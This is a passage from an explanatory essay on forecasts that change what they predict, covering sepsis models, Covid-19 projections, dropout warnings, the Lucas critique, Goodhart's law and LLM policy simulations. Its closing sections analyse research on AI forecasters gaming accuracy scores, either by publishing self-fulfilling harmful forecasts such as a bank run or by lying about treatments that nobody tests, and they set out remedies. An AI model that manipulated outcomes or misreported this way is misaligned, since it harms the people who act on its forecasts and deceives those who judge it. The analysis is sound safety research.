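Real hospitals rarely start from such uniform policies, and the table fails if the mix of patients changes too. But in numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even with treatments that helped on average. They object to American and European medical regulators' plans to monitor models mainly by predictive performance, which could miss such harm.

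They also prove that if a model is calibrated both on old records and after doctors start to use it, it has not changed patients' outcomes. If patients given a 40% risk still have the outcome 40% of the time, either doctors treat them as before or the change in treatment made no difference. The theorem doesn't cover a model whose forecasts already account for treatment. For the sepsis patients, such a model would forecast 20%, which would be wrong on the old records and right on the new ones.

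Retraining can make a self-fulfilling forecast worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients die without ECMO, so the retrained model lowers their predicted chance to 0%. Even if ECMO later improved enough to save a third of such patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show it, because none of them would receive the treatment.

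### What the early Covid-19 projections assumed

Epidemic forecasters rarely have an untreated group, because a government's response usually covers the whole country. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9. White's *How models change the world* calls the report pivotal in steering the British response to Covid-19. Report 9 projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if the authorities took no measures and people didn't change their behaviour, which it described as an unlikely combination. It also projected that under each of several moderate policies, hospitals would have far fewer intensive-care beds than they needed.

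The report concluded that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time". The government dropped its moderate approach and adopted almost all the recommended measures within days. Far fewer than 510,000 people died that spring, and some critics said the model had been too pessimistic.

Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, reply that this compares the outcome with the wrong number. A prediction describes what will happen, whereas a projection describes what would happen under stated conditions. The figure of 510,000 was a projection that assumed no action, so it no longer applied once Britain took extensive measures. On this view, Report 9 helped determine which of its projections would apply, rather than defeating itself.

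This defence works against anyone who treated 510,000 as a plain prediction, but it doesn't show that the projection was right. In 2021, Joseph Friedman and colleagues assessed international forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and suggested that models of this type tend to overestimate transmission. Infections rarely keep growing exponentially for long, because governments and individuals respond as conditions get worse. In many places people cut their contacts before any official order. A scenario in which nobody responds might therefore never have happened, and comparing real outcomes with it may exaggerate what the official measures achieved.

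Suppose a model projects 100,000 deaths without a lockdown and 20,000 with one. The government imposes a lockdown and 30,000 people die. The relevant projection was 20,000, which was too low, but a critic who compares the deaths with the 100,000 projection will conclude that the model was far too high. Suppose also that without a lockdown, enough people would have stayed at home to limit deaths to 50,000. The lockdown then saved 20,000 lives, while the model had implied 80,000. Friedman and colleagues recommend judging policy models by their error in estimating this difference between scenarios, but concede that the scenario that didn't happen is hard to assess.

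Critics and defenders have argued over whether changed behaviour or faulty modelling explains the gaps between projections and outcomes. Often both do, because leaving out a predictable reaction is a modelling choice. Van Basshuysen and colleagues accept that Report 9 allowed for different policies but not for people becoming cautious on their own, which may have made important parts of the model inaccurate. This omission matters little for estimating how bad an unchecked epidemic could be, but much more for deciding whether compulsory measures are justified.

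Behaviour also affects projections of what a policy will do. The Imperial model's results depended heavily on its estimate of how much social distancing reduces contact, and people who obey the same rule can behave very differently. For most of the pandemic, Germany allowed a household to meet one additional person at a time. Someone could comply by seeing a different friend every night or the same friend each time, and the second spreads far less disease. How cautious people are depends partly on how alarming the published projections look.

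It is harder to say how much of this caution came from the model. Van Basshuysen and colleagues have good evidence that Report 9 influenced policy. The government's scientific advisers stopped offering lists of options and called for immediate school closures two days after they first discussed the report. But van Basshuysen and colleagues consider its direct effect on the public more speculative, since people could also have reacted to news of rising infections.

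If people wrongly think a warning has failed, they may also be less likely to heed the next one. In autumn 2020 the same advisers urged a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think controversy over the spring projections may have contributed to the refusal.

### When "the warning worked" is an excuse

Van Basshuysen and colleagues propose judging epidemic models partly by whether they changed the epidemic for the better. They compare a modeller to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking and gets more exercise. If the patient changes his habits and survives, nobody thinks less of the doctor.

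The claim that a warning prevented what it predicted could excuse any failed forecast. Someone who predicts a catastrophe every year can claim each time to have prevented it. Van Basshuysen and colleagues rule out a related abuse, where modellers exaggerate a danger to provoke a response. They want "no wishful modelling", and would consider a model's effects only after its use. But a forecaster who makes an honest mistake can still take credit for the good outcome, so a claim of prevention needs its own evidence.

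A forecaster can begin by stating in advance what will happen without action, what action would change this, and by how much. We can then check whether enough people acted to account for the gap. Suppose the sepsis model puts patients at 40% risk, but only a tenth of them receive the treatment that halves it. The earlier formula gives an expected rate of

40% × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 38%

If only 20% of the patients collapse, prevention explains two percentage points of the gap, and something else must explain the other eighteen.

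Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction provides weaker evidence, because other things change at the same time. During the first wave of Covid-19, I.M. Matters notes, one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts after changes in patients and care altered the pattern of warnings. Attributing the change in warnings to successful treatment would have been wrong. A randomised trial, in which only some doctors see the predictions, avoids this mistake.

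When no trial is possible, a treatment threshold can provide a comparison group. Patients whom a model scores at 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but a hospital with a 30% cutoff treats only those at 31%. The table shows what the hospital would find by comparing the two groups in each of the situations described earlier.

| Forecast | Treated? | Rate if the model is right and treatment halves the risk | Rate if the model doubles the true risk and treatment is useless |
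|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | No | 29% | 14.5% |
| 31% | Yes | 15.5% | 15.5% |

Patients treated after a warning may do well because the treatment worked or because the warning was wrong. If staff treat only patients whose risk scores exceed a cutoff, comparing patients just above and just below it can distinguish the two explanations, since only an effective treatment produces a sudden drop in bad outcomes at the cutoff. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It measures the effect only for people near the cutoff, and fails if staff adjust scores to move particular patients across it.

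### Accurate dropout warnings in Wisconsin

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a warning system that Wisconsin introduced in 2012. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, such as test scores, family income and the size of the school, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It then placed pupils in risk categories for school staff to consult.

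The predictions were good. Over nearly a decade, about 97% of pupils in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with 70% of those in the high-risk category. But when Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils on either side of a cutoff, they estimated that a higher-risk label had raised the chance of graduating on time by only about 5% (95% confidence interval −2% to 12%). The system may have helped modestly or made no difference. The estimate was just as uncertain for only the schools that actively used the system.

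Earlier randomised trials of similar systems were also disappointing. One covered 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on the number of students who were suspended or had low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

A warning can prevent something only if someone knows what to do about it. Wisconsin's education department advised schools to look at high-risk pupils first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department didn't prescribe what schools should do next, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. The data therefore can't show whether schools ignored the warnings or responded with help that didn't work.

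Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual predictions. Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated by income and race that facts about a pupil's school and district predict dropout almost as well as the full model. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that offering help to pupils in the schools with the worst prospects would have raised graduation at least as much as choosing pupils by individual scores.

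Their calculation assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If some pupils in a struggling school would benefit much more than others, individual information could still be useful, but it would have to identify those pupils, and a dropout score doesn't measure who would benefit. Perdomo and colleagues also caution against applying the result to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in Wisconsin, predictions for whole schools or districts would be just as reliable and offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

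## Policy advice and the behaviour it changes

Governments often want to know what people will do under a policy that doesn't exist yet. Most of the evidence comes from how people behaved under earlier policies, and they may behave differently once the policy changes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that this undermined the standard method of economic policy advice, an argument now known as the Lucas critique.

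### A trade-off that fades when a government relies on it

Unemployment has often been lower in years when prices rose quickly, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve. The large statistical models of the 1970s included it and implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, actually follows

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

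Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment here. In Lucas's version, a seller who sees the price of a product rise can't tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. If the rise is a surprise, the seller assumes it partly reflects real demand and produces more.

For decades inflation has varied around 2%, and people expect 2%. The formula for unemployment then becomes 7 − 0.5 × inflation, which is the line an adviser finds in the data. It implies that 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 4%, so the adviser recommends aiming for 6%. The table assumes that people expect inflation to match the previous year's.

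| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| First year of the new policy | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Second year | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Return to the old policy | 2% | 6% | 8% |

The advice works for a year. After that, the country has higher inflation and no less unemployment than before, and returning to the earlier inflation rate requires a year of 8% unemployment. To hold unemployment at 4%, the government would have to push inflation four points above what people expect every year, to 6%, then 10%, then 14%, and so on.

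The adviser's line fitted the data well. But its constant of 7 was really 6 plus half of the expected inflation rate, and the new policy changed that rate. Lucas wrote the general problem as

next state of the economy = F(present state, policy, θ(λ), chance)

where θ stands for people's behaviour and λ for the rule that policymakers follow. The standard method estimated θ under one rule and kept it fixed while simulating another.

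The slope can change as well as the constant. In Lucas's model, the share of a surprise price rise that sellers attribute to their own product is

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If both are 4, sellers attribute half of the surprise to their own product. If erratic policy raises σ² to 12, they attribute only a quarter to it, and the same surprise produces half as much extra output. A government that keeps surprising people therefore weakens the effect it relies on.

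Lucas's critique also applies to policies that have larger effects than predicted. One of his examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Earlier estimates had in effect assumed that companies would expect the credit to be permanent. If they expect it to last about a year and not to return for about five years, they hurry to buy while it is available. Lucas calculated that the effect could be about 4.5 times as large as the earlier method implied, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower that figure.

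Lucas praised economic models' short-term forecasts, which forecasters kept accurate by refitting the equations as new data came in. But refitting, like retraining, accounts for a change in behaviour only after it has happened.

### Expectations that match the model

A policymaker's model therefore needs some account of how people form expectations. The most influential one came from Muth (1961), who proposed in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* that people's expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. If the theory did much better than firms' own forecasts, someone could profit by speculating on the difference or selling the firms a better forecast.

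Muth's main example was a crop that growers must plant before they know its price. Suppose that for every dollar above normal they expect the price to be, they plant enough extra to push it 50 cents below normal. If they expect a price $20 above normal, it ends up $10 below. With average weather, growers are right only if they expect the normal price, and Muth hypothesized that they do.

The normal price is a fixed point, like the correct forecasts in the 1954 theorem. But Muth assumed people had already found it and concluded that publishing it would have no substantial effect unless the forecaster had inside information.

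For a policymaker, the requirement is that the inflation people expect in the model must equal the inflation that the model says will follow. Suppose a government wants lower unemployment but also dislikes inflation, and so always chooses

inflation = 3 + 0.5 × expected inflation

If people expect 2% inflation, they get 4%, so 2% can't be a rational expectation. If they expect 4%, they get 5%. Only an expectation of 6% matches the inflation that results, and since nobody is then surprised, unemployment is also 6%. A government that commits itself to 2% inflation, and is believed, gets the same unemployment with inflation four points lower.

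Lucas also argued that economists can hope to predict the response to a policy rule that people understand, because economists and the public are then forecasting the same thing, but have little chance of predicting the response to a series of improvised decisions. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will react, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence".

### How much the critique has mattered in practice

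Few economists dispute the logic of the Lucas critique, but many have doubted its practical importance. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" supporting the critique empirically. A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), reported that empirical support for the critique disappeared once it discounted studies with questionable models.

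Estimates suggest that during the late twentieth century the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, changed how it responded to inflation, yet simple models based only on past data often seemed to stay stable. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, showed how both could be true. He simulated an economy in which people had rational expectations and the central bank changed its rule about as much as the Federal Reserve had. A model that ignored expectations still looked fairly stable when he fitted it to the simulated data, because the changes in the rule were modest and behaviour was not very sensitive to them.

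Lubik and Surico (2006) replied in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* that the usual tests were too weak because they assume that random shocks to a model's equations are equally large before and after the policy change. But the American economy became much less volatile after the Federal Reserve began fighting inflation much harder around 1980. When Lubik and Surico allowed for this, they found that the equations had changed too, both in American data and in simulations.

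These results conflict less than the titles suggest. An old model may be good enough for judging a small change in interest rates, but it is a poor guide to a new policy regime. The size of a policy change is not all that matters, though. Lucas pointed out that even a modest tax can change behaviour at once if the government announces that it is temporary, because households pay it partly by saving less.

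Past data can also be more useful than Lucas's critique suggests. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows that researchers can work out the effects of a new rule if they know how the economy responded to immediate policy surprises and to news about future policy. The method is immune to the critique in a broad family of linear models, but it needs good evidence about many kinds of news.

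### What people actually expect

The assumption of rational expectations has held up less well than the critique itself. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025), in *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy*, report that American households on average expected inflation of about 8% a year over the next five years, and firms about 4.5%, compared with the Federal Reserve's target of 2%. Households' expectations closely follow the price of petrol, which they see every day. They also differ by political party. Early in Donald Trump's second term, Republicans expected inflation of about zero and Democrats nearly 10%.

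Muth allowed for individual forecasting errors as long as they were not strongly correlated, since they would then largely cancel out. But millions of people who look at the same petrol prices make the same error. Beliefs about the economy also vary with education. *Households’ Macroeconomic Beliefs* describes a survey by Piccolo, Russo and colleagues (2026) in which college-educated respondents saw a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, much as professional forecasters do, while those with less education tended to blame problems with supply.

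One way to get around this difficulty is to ask people what they would expect. For *Macro Theory with Measured Expectations* (2026), Luetticke, Roth and colleagues surveyed American households just before Federal Reserve meetings. They described two possible interest-rate decisions, recorded what people expected under each, and entered the answers into a model of household spending.

Two of the surveys concerned interest rate increases of 0.4 percentage points. For the March 2021 survey, the model implied that the increase would raise consumption by 0.27%. For the March 2022 survey, it implied a fall of 0.56%. Households in 2021 thought that higher rates would mean lower inflation, which would leave them better off. In 2022 they expected higher rates to bring more inflation, perhaps because they took the increase as a sign that the central bank was worried. The 2021 survey involved a projected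 future rate and the 2022 survey an immediate increase, which may explain part of the difference. The consumption figures come from the model, since nobody could observe spending under both decisions.

If people misread policy, a model with rational expectations will mispredict their response. But this does not justify ignoring expectations altogether. People seem to have interpreted the same increase in interest rates differently a year apart, so a model that assumed a fixed relationship between rates and spending would have been wrong at least once.

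### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, also writing about monetary policy, similarly observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when the authorities use them for control. Kehrenberg and colleagues quote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In its popular form, Goodhart's law is about measures. Suppose a health ministry rewards hospitals for short waiting lists, and the hospitals delay adding patients to the lists. The lists get shorter, but patients wait as long as before. This can happen without anyone changing their expectations about the future.

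In the inflation example, by contrast, the adviser's prediction of how inflation affects unemployment has failed, but the inflation rate still measures how fast prices are rising. Firms that raise wages because they expect 6% inflation aren't manipulating a statistic. Goodhart's original remark covers this case too, but Lucas explained why the relationship breaks down and what a better model would need.

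Drivers who fill a road because they were told it was empty can defeat that advice without manipulating a measure, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, and without thinking about future policy.

### A poverty score that people learn to pass

Goodhart's law most often affects practical advice that involves scoring rules. Suppose a government wants to help poor households but can't observe their incomes. A study of 1,000 households, half of them poor, finds that 80% of the poor ones and 20% of the others have no motorbike. An adviser recommends paying $100 a month to every household without a motorbike.

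| | Poor recipients | Other recipients | Share of recipients who are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before people know the rule | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Half of motorbike owners register it to a relative | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| All owners do so | 500 | 500 | 50% |

When half of the owners adapt, the monthly cost rises from $50,000 to $75,000, and the amount going to households that aren't poor triples to $30,000. This happens because richer owners outnumber poor ones, even though both are equally willing to hide a motorbike. Once everyone adapts, the rule picks out poor households no better than chance.

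Some of the change is welcome, since 50 more poor households receive help. But these figures don't count the loss to a poor household that had to sell a motorbike to qualify. An adviser who looked only at the original study would not have foreseen either effect.

Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could receive several kinds of state support. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported in 2011 that the number of households scoring just low enough to qualify jumped after local officials obtained the formula. The jump was exactly at the cutoff and was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. They attributed it to corruption, so the people who changed their behaviour in response to the rule included those who were supposed to apply it.

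A scoring rule can also encourage behaviour that the organisation wants. If a lender rewards borrowers for paying on time and they start to do so, the lender loses nothing. The benefit is less clear in an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, in which a family buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. Buying the books raises the student's predicted success immediately, but it helps the student only if someone reads them.

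Lucas's advice that governments tell citizens their policy rules doesn't apply easily to rules such as poverty scores. An inflation target works better when people understand it and can plan around it, but the same kind of planning makes a poverty score work worse when people know its exact formula. Keeping the formula secret, however, prevents applicants from challenging mistakes in it.

### Language models as a simulated public

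Researchers have begun to use language models to predict how people would respond to untried policies. This is attractive because a language model can process a description of the new policy, whereas a statistical relationship reflects only old ones. Whether the Lucas critique still applies depends on where the predicted behaviour comes from.

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, tested the idea on movement in the United Arab Emirates during the Covid-19 pandemic. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ten invented residents with different jobs, nationalities and attitudes to risk. For each resident and date, the model read how strict the government's rules were and estimated how likely the resident was to do things such as go to work. They then converted its answers into predicted changes in movement and compared these predictions with phone location data.

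| Type of place | Typical error, statistical model | Typical error, simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Public transport stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |

On average, the simulated residents' error was 20.7% lower than the statistical model's, but only because the statistical model did extremely badly on workplaces. Across the other five categories, the simulated residents' average error was about 18% higher. The test also covered only ten dates, and Gemini may have learned from its training data what happened during the pandemic.

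A more basic problem is that much of the accuracy came from the conversion step. Koaik and colleagues multiplied the model's answers by one number and added another, choosing both to fit movement between April 2020 and March 2021. Without that step, the average error tripled, from 25.8 to 78.3. The method therefore relies heavily on a relationship observed under one set of policies, which Lucas warned against. The simulated residents also saw the policy but not the forecast, so the method can't show what would happen if the government published its prediction that most people would stay at home.

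*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) let the simulated public adapt over time. One language model set income taxes for 100 simulated workers, with characteristics taken from American census data, and each worker decided how many hours to work. The tax-setter did much better when it waited for the workers to adjust. It achieved 62% of the best possible welfare score when it could change taxes every 8 steps, compared with 90% when it waited 128 steps.

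Karten and colleagues model how workers respond to the policy, which is a real advance on assuming fixed behaviour. They also let the workers vote on who should set taxes, and write that this "mitigates the Lucas critique" because the rules can evolve with the economy. That claim goes too far, because voting changes the rules but doesn't show that real workers would respond to them as the simulated ones do. The simulated workers also learned mainly from the results of their past choices, whereas Lucas was worried about people who look ahead, such as someone who delays a bonus because a tax cut is coming.

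Economic simulators with forward-looking households can supply some of what is missing. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, put a language model in charge of policy in six simulated economies of a kind central banks use. They judged its decisions by what happened next in the simulation, since advice can sound sensible and still have bad effects. The simulated economies react to the model's decisions but not to the news that an AI system is making them. Under Lucas's argument, this could matter. People can learn a published rule for setting interest rates, but may find it much harder to anticipate a language model whose reasoning changes with the wording of its instructions.

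Of these studies, *PoliticalSim* (2026) comes closest to modelling a response to published information. It measures how many simulated voters switch after hearing opinion poll results, the problem Herbert Simon studied in 1954. An adviser could likewise test a forecast by showing it to a simulated public before releasing it. This test would be useful only if language models react to forecasts as people do, but on the two simulated roads they did not.

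### When the public and the government ask the same model

AI may also change the behaviour governments are trying to predict. *What do inflation expectations actually measure*, an article on the Phillips curve, notes that more firms now use automated systems that adjust prices very frequently, and argues that the effect of expected inflation on prices therefore can't be constant. A simulation based on how firms set prices ten years ago could be wrong today even if it described those firms perfectly.

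If many households ask the same assistant what a rise in interest rates means for them, they might come to share expectations too. Muth's argument that individual errors cancel out would then be weaker, as it already is for petrol prices. A finance ministry that used the same model to simulate those households might find its forecasts unusually accurate, but it would have little warning if the model, the ministry and the public were all wrong together.

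In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a narrower version of this concern. It warned that weaknesses in widely used AI models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis. Like the research on investors, the warning is about how firms respond to shared advice. The committee did not estimate how much that advice would change the risks it describes.

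Evidence about AI advice to governments comes almost entirely from simulations and historical data. None of the four studies of language models follows a ministry or central bank that acted on a model's recommendation. To find out whether such advice defeats itself, researchers would need to know what the system recommended, whether officials followed the recommendation, what the public knew about it, and what happened in comparable places that did not use the system.

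## Advisers that allow for their own influence

Researchers need to know how an audience responds to advice to find out whether the advice defeats itself, and an adviser needs much the same knowledge to prevent that. Some remedies stop people's reactions from making a forecast wrong, while others measure the reactions so that the adviser can allow for them. But an adviser who can predict reactions can also exploit them. If the adviser is rewarded only for accuracy, the best-scoring forecast may be one that harms the people who believe it.

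### A forecast for each response

The authority opened its relief channel whenever the published flood risk for the river reached 50%, so no single forecast could be correct. The forecaster could instead publish both a 70% risk if the channel stays closed and a 10% risk if it opens. The authority would then open the channel, and both figures would remain correct. Climate scientists similarly make a separate temperature forecast for each air pollution scenario.

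Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij work out when this is possible in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If A is the response and Y is the outcome, they require that

P(Y | A, forecast) = P(Y | A)

The forecast must affect the outcome only through the response. If residents who read a high figure also pile sandbags along the bank, the risk with the channel closed depends on the forecast, and a correct figure may not exist. Report 9 on Covid-19 had a similar weakness, because people also became cautious of their own accord.

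A bank could likewise forecast an applicant's risk of default separately for each interest rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues think this could account for the rate's effect on repayment, but not for applicants who change their finances to look safer.

Conditional forecasts suit an audience that makes one decision. Commuters decide separately, so they could read that road B will take 44 minutes if nobody switches, 60 if 20 drivers do and 100 if 70 do, and still not know which figure to plan for.

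### Advising fewer people, or advising them later

The traffic service can avoid that difficulty by telling only some of the drivers to switch. If half of those who receive the tip follow it, sending it to 40 drivers on A moves 20 of them to B, and both roads take 60 minutes. This meets the obedience condition only if the service has estimated compliance correctly. If 80% follow the tip, 32 drivers switch, and B takes 69.6 minutes while A takes 50.4. If a second service also moves 20 drivers, and neither service knows about the other, B takes 76 minutes.

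Once the roads are balanced, drivers do equally well whichever message they received. Job vacancies are different because only one applicant gets each job. An adviser who tells half of the job seekers about a vacancy gives them an advantage over the rest. Choosing the half at random is fair, but it keeps the adviser from matching people with the jobs that suit them best.

Forecasters can also leave people less time to react. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who kept to "brief time horizons", too short for new public-health measures to affect the figures much. Such forecasts are more accurate because people can do little about them, but for the same reason they are less useful as warnings. Holding a forecast back until people have acted gives them no help, and in financial markets a delay also benefits anyone who sees the forecast early.

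### Measuring the response

An adviser who must publish one figure for everybody needs to know the response function, but may not be able to learn it from ordinary records. Suppose the resort always forecasts 60,000 visitors for sunny weekends and 40,000 for cloudy ones. The manager can't tell how much the weather affects the crowds and how much the forecast does, because the two always change together. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves more generally that if a fixed rule calculates each forecast from a person's features, records of features, forecasts and outcomes are not enough to identify the forecast's effect.

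Random variation solves this. On sunny weekends, the manager could toss a coin to decide whether to publish a forecast of 55,000 or 65,000. If the crowds then average 52,500 and 47,500 respectively, each extra thousand in the forecast keeps 500 people away, and a forecast of 53,300 would come true.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also describe two situations in which an organisation may not need to randomise:

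- The system sorts people into a few categories. People with nearly identical features can then receive different labels, as pupils near a cutoff did in Wisconsin.
- The model is more complicated than the process it describes. It then gives different forecasts to similar people for no good reason, and these differences can serve a similar purpose to random ones.

In each case the organisation must have recorded the predictions it made, as well as people's features and outcomes.

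Ignoring the response can be costly. If each point in a forecast adds α points to the outcome, a model fitted under one set of forecasts becomes less accurate when a new set replaces it. With squared error, the increase is

α² × average squared difference between the old and new forecasts

If α is 0.5 and the forecasts differ by 10 points, the extra error is 25, the same as missing by five points every time.

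This approach assumes that people react only to their own forecasts. Where people affect one another, as on roads, an experiment has to vary the advice for whole cities or regions, as Google and the Danish researchers did. Experiments also require an adviser to publish some forecasts it expects to be wrong, which does little harm at a beach but could be dangerous for a patient with sepsis. If people learn that some forecasts are experimental, they may trust all of them less, which changes the response the adviser is trying to measure.

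### Choosing advice for its results

Once an adviser knows how people respond to its advice, accuracy is no longer the obvious goal. In the river case, an accurate forecast left residents in more danger than a false one.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) therefore treats the model's output as a decision to be judged by its results. The paper assumes a function p*(x, ŷ) that gives the probability of an outcome for a person with features x who receives decision ŷ. The best decision for each person is then the ŷ with the lowest expected loss, where the loss can express any goal.

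For example, suppose tutoring would raise one pupil's chance of graduating from 60% to 75% and another's from 30% to 35%. Using the same four estimates, a school that wants as many graduates as possible would tutor the first pupil, while a school that gives priority to pupils with the poorest prospects would tutor the second.

Perdomo gives a simple loss of this kind, −y, which rewards a model for good outcomes whatever it forecasts. If the model's output is a published probability, this loss encourages exaggeration. The river authority opens the channel at any forecast of 50% or more, so the model could repeatedly announce a 100% risk. Residents would eventually notice that floods were rare and stop believing the forecasts. The model could achieve the same result honestly by recommending that the authority open the channel and giving the 70% and 10% forecasts as the reason.

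Kim and Perdomo don't assume that p* is easy to learn. Their framework excludes people who change their features to get a better decision, such as households that hide a motorbike to qualify for support.

### When accuracy rewards a harmful forecast

Suppose a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes 10%, few readers worry and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 99%, readers hurry to withdraw their savings and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts would be correct, but a forecast that matches the true probability p has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 99%. A system that minimises squared error would therefore publish 99%, making a run that ruins the bank almost certain.

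The score rewards certainty about the outcome, whether or not the bank survives, so with other numbers it could favour saving the bank. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the worst case for a very powerful system: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

Squared error is an example of a proper scoring rule, a way of marking forecasts so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. This guarantee assumes that the report can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show how it fails otherwise. In their version of the bank example, a published probability p leads to a run with probability

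f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would come true. The table shows how squared error ranks them against two forecasts that wouldn't.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 100% gets the best score, but it is inaccurate and makes a run more likely than any of the accurate forecasts would.

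A slightly dishonest forecast can score better than an honest one because it adds very little error and can make the outcome more predictable. The video platform's stable forecast was that 76.7% of visitors would finish a popular video. If it publishes 77.7%, the actual share rises by a quarter of a point, so the forecast is three-quarters of a point too high. That mistake adds about 0.00006 to the average squared error, but visitors also become slightly more predictable, which subtracts about 0.00134. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the response varies smoothly, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never both honest and best-scoring.

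With squared error and two possible outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most

L × (distance of the forecast from 50%)

where L is the most that the outcome can move for each point in the forecast. The video platform's optimal forecast of 90% reaches this limit. With L = 0.25, the limit is 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, and the actual share was 80%. In simulations with simple linear responses, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5–10%.

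Other scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as we like when a question has two answers, but no proper scoring rule can guarantee this for questions with three or more. The two-answer rules are also impractical. If L is 0.5 and the permitted error is 0.01 on the paper's scale, its rule penalises a small mistake near a probability of two-thirds about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. When several forecasts would come true, such a rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them.

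Oesterheld and colleagues suggest rewarding stability instead, as ordinary retraining does. In the bank example, retraining leads to an honest forecast without manipulating the bank's customers, but it doesn't protect them, because the starting point determines which forecast it reaches. A system that starts at 59% ends up at 10%, while one that starts at 61% ends up at 90%.

### Lies that nobody can check

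Forecasters can also manipulate conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues show this with an example adapted from earlier work. In medical terms, suppose surgery works for 50% of patients and a drug works for 25%. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the hospital chooses surgery, and the forecaster's average squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says that surgery works for only 20%, the hospital chooses the drug, the error falls to 0.19, and the lie goes undetected because nobody has the surgery.

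One repair is to pay the forecaster mainly for results. Suppose each success earns 1 point, and accuracy earns up to 0.2 more. An honest forecaster then expects

0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.65 points

and the liar expects

0.25 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1875) = 0.41 points

The bonus for accuracy must be smaller than the difference between the options' results, so the hospital has to know roughly how large that difference is. It also has to put a value on every outcome, which is harder when treatments have side effects.

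Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to estimate how much of a forecaster's error comes from chance and subtract that amount. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards the more predictable treatment. This method requires at least two results for each treatment the hospital uses, and it still doesn't penalise a forecaster for lying about a treatment the hospital doesn't use.

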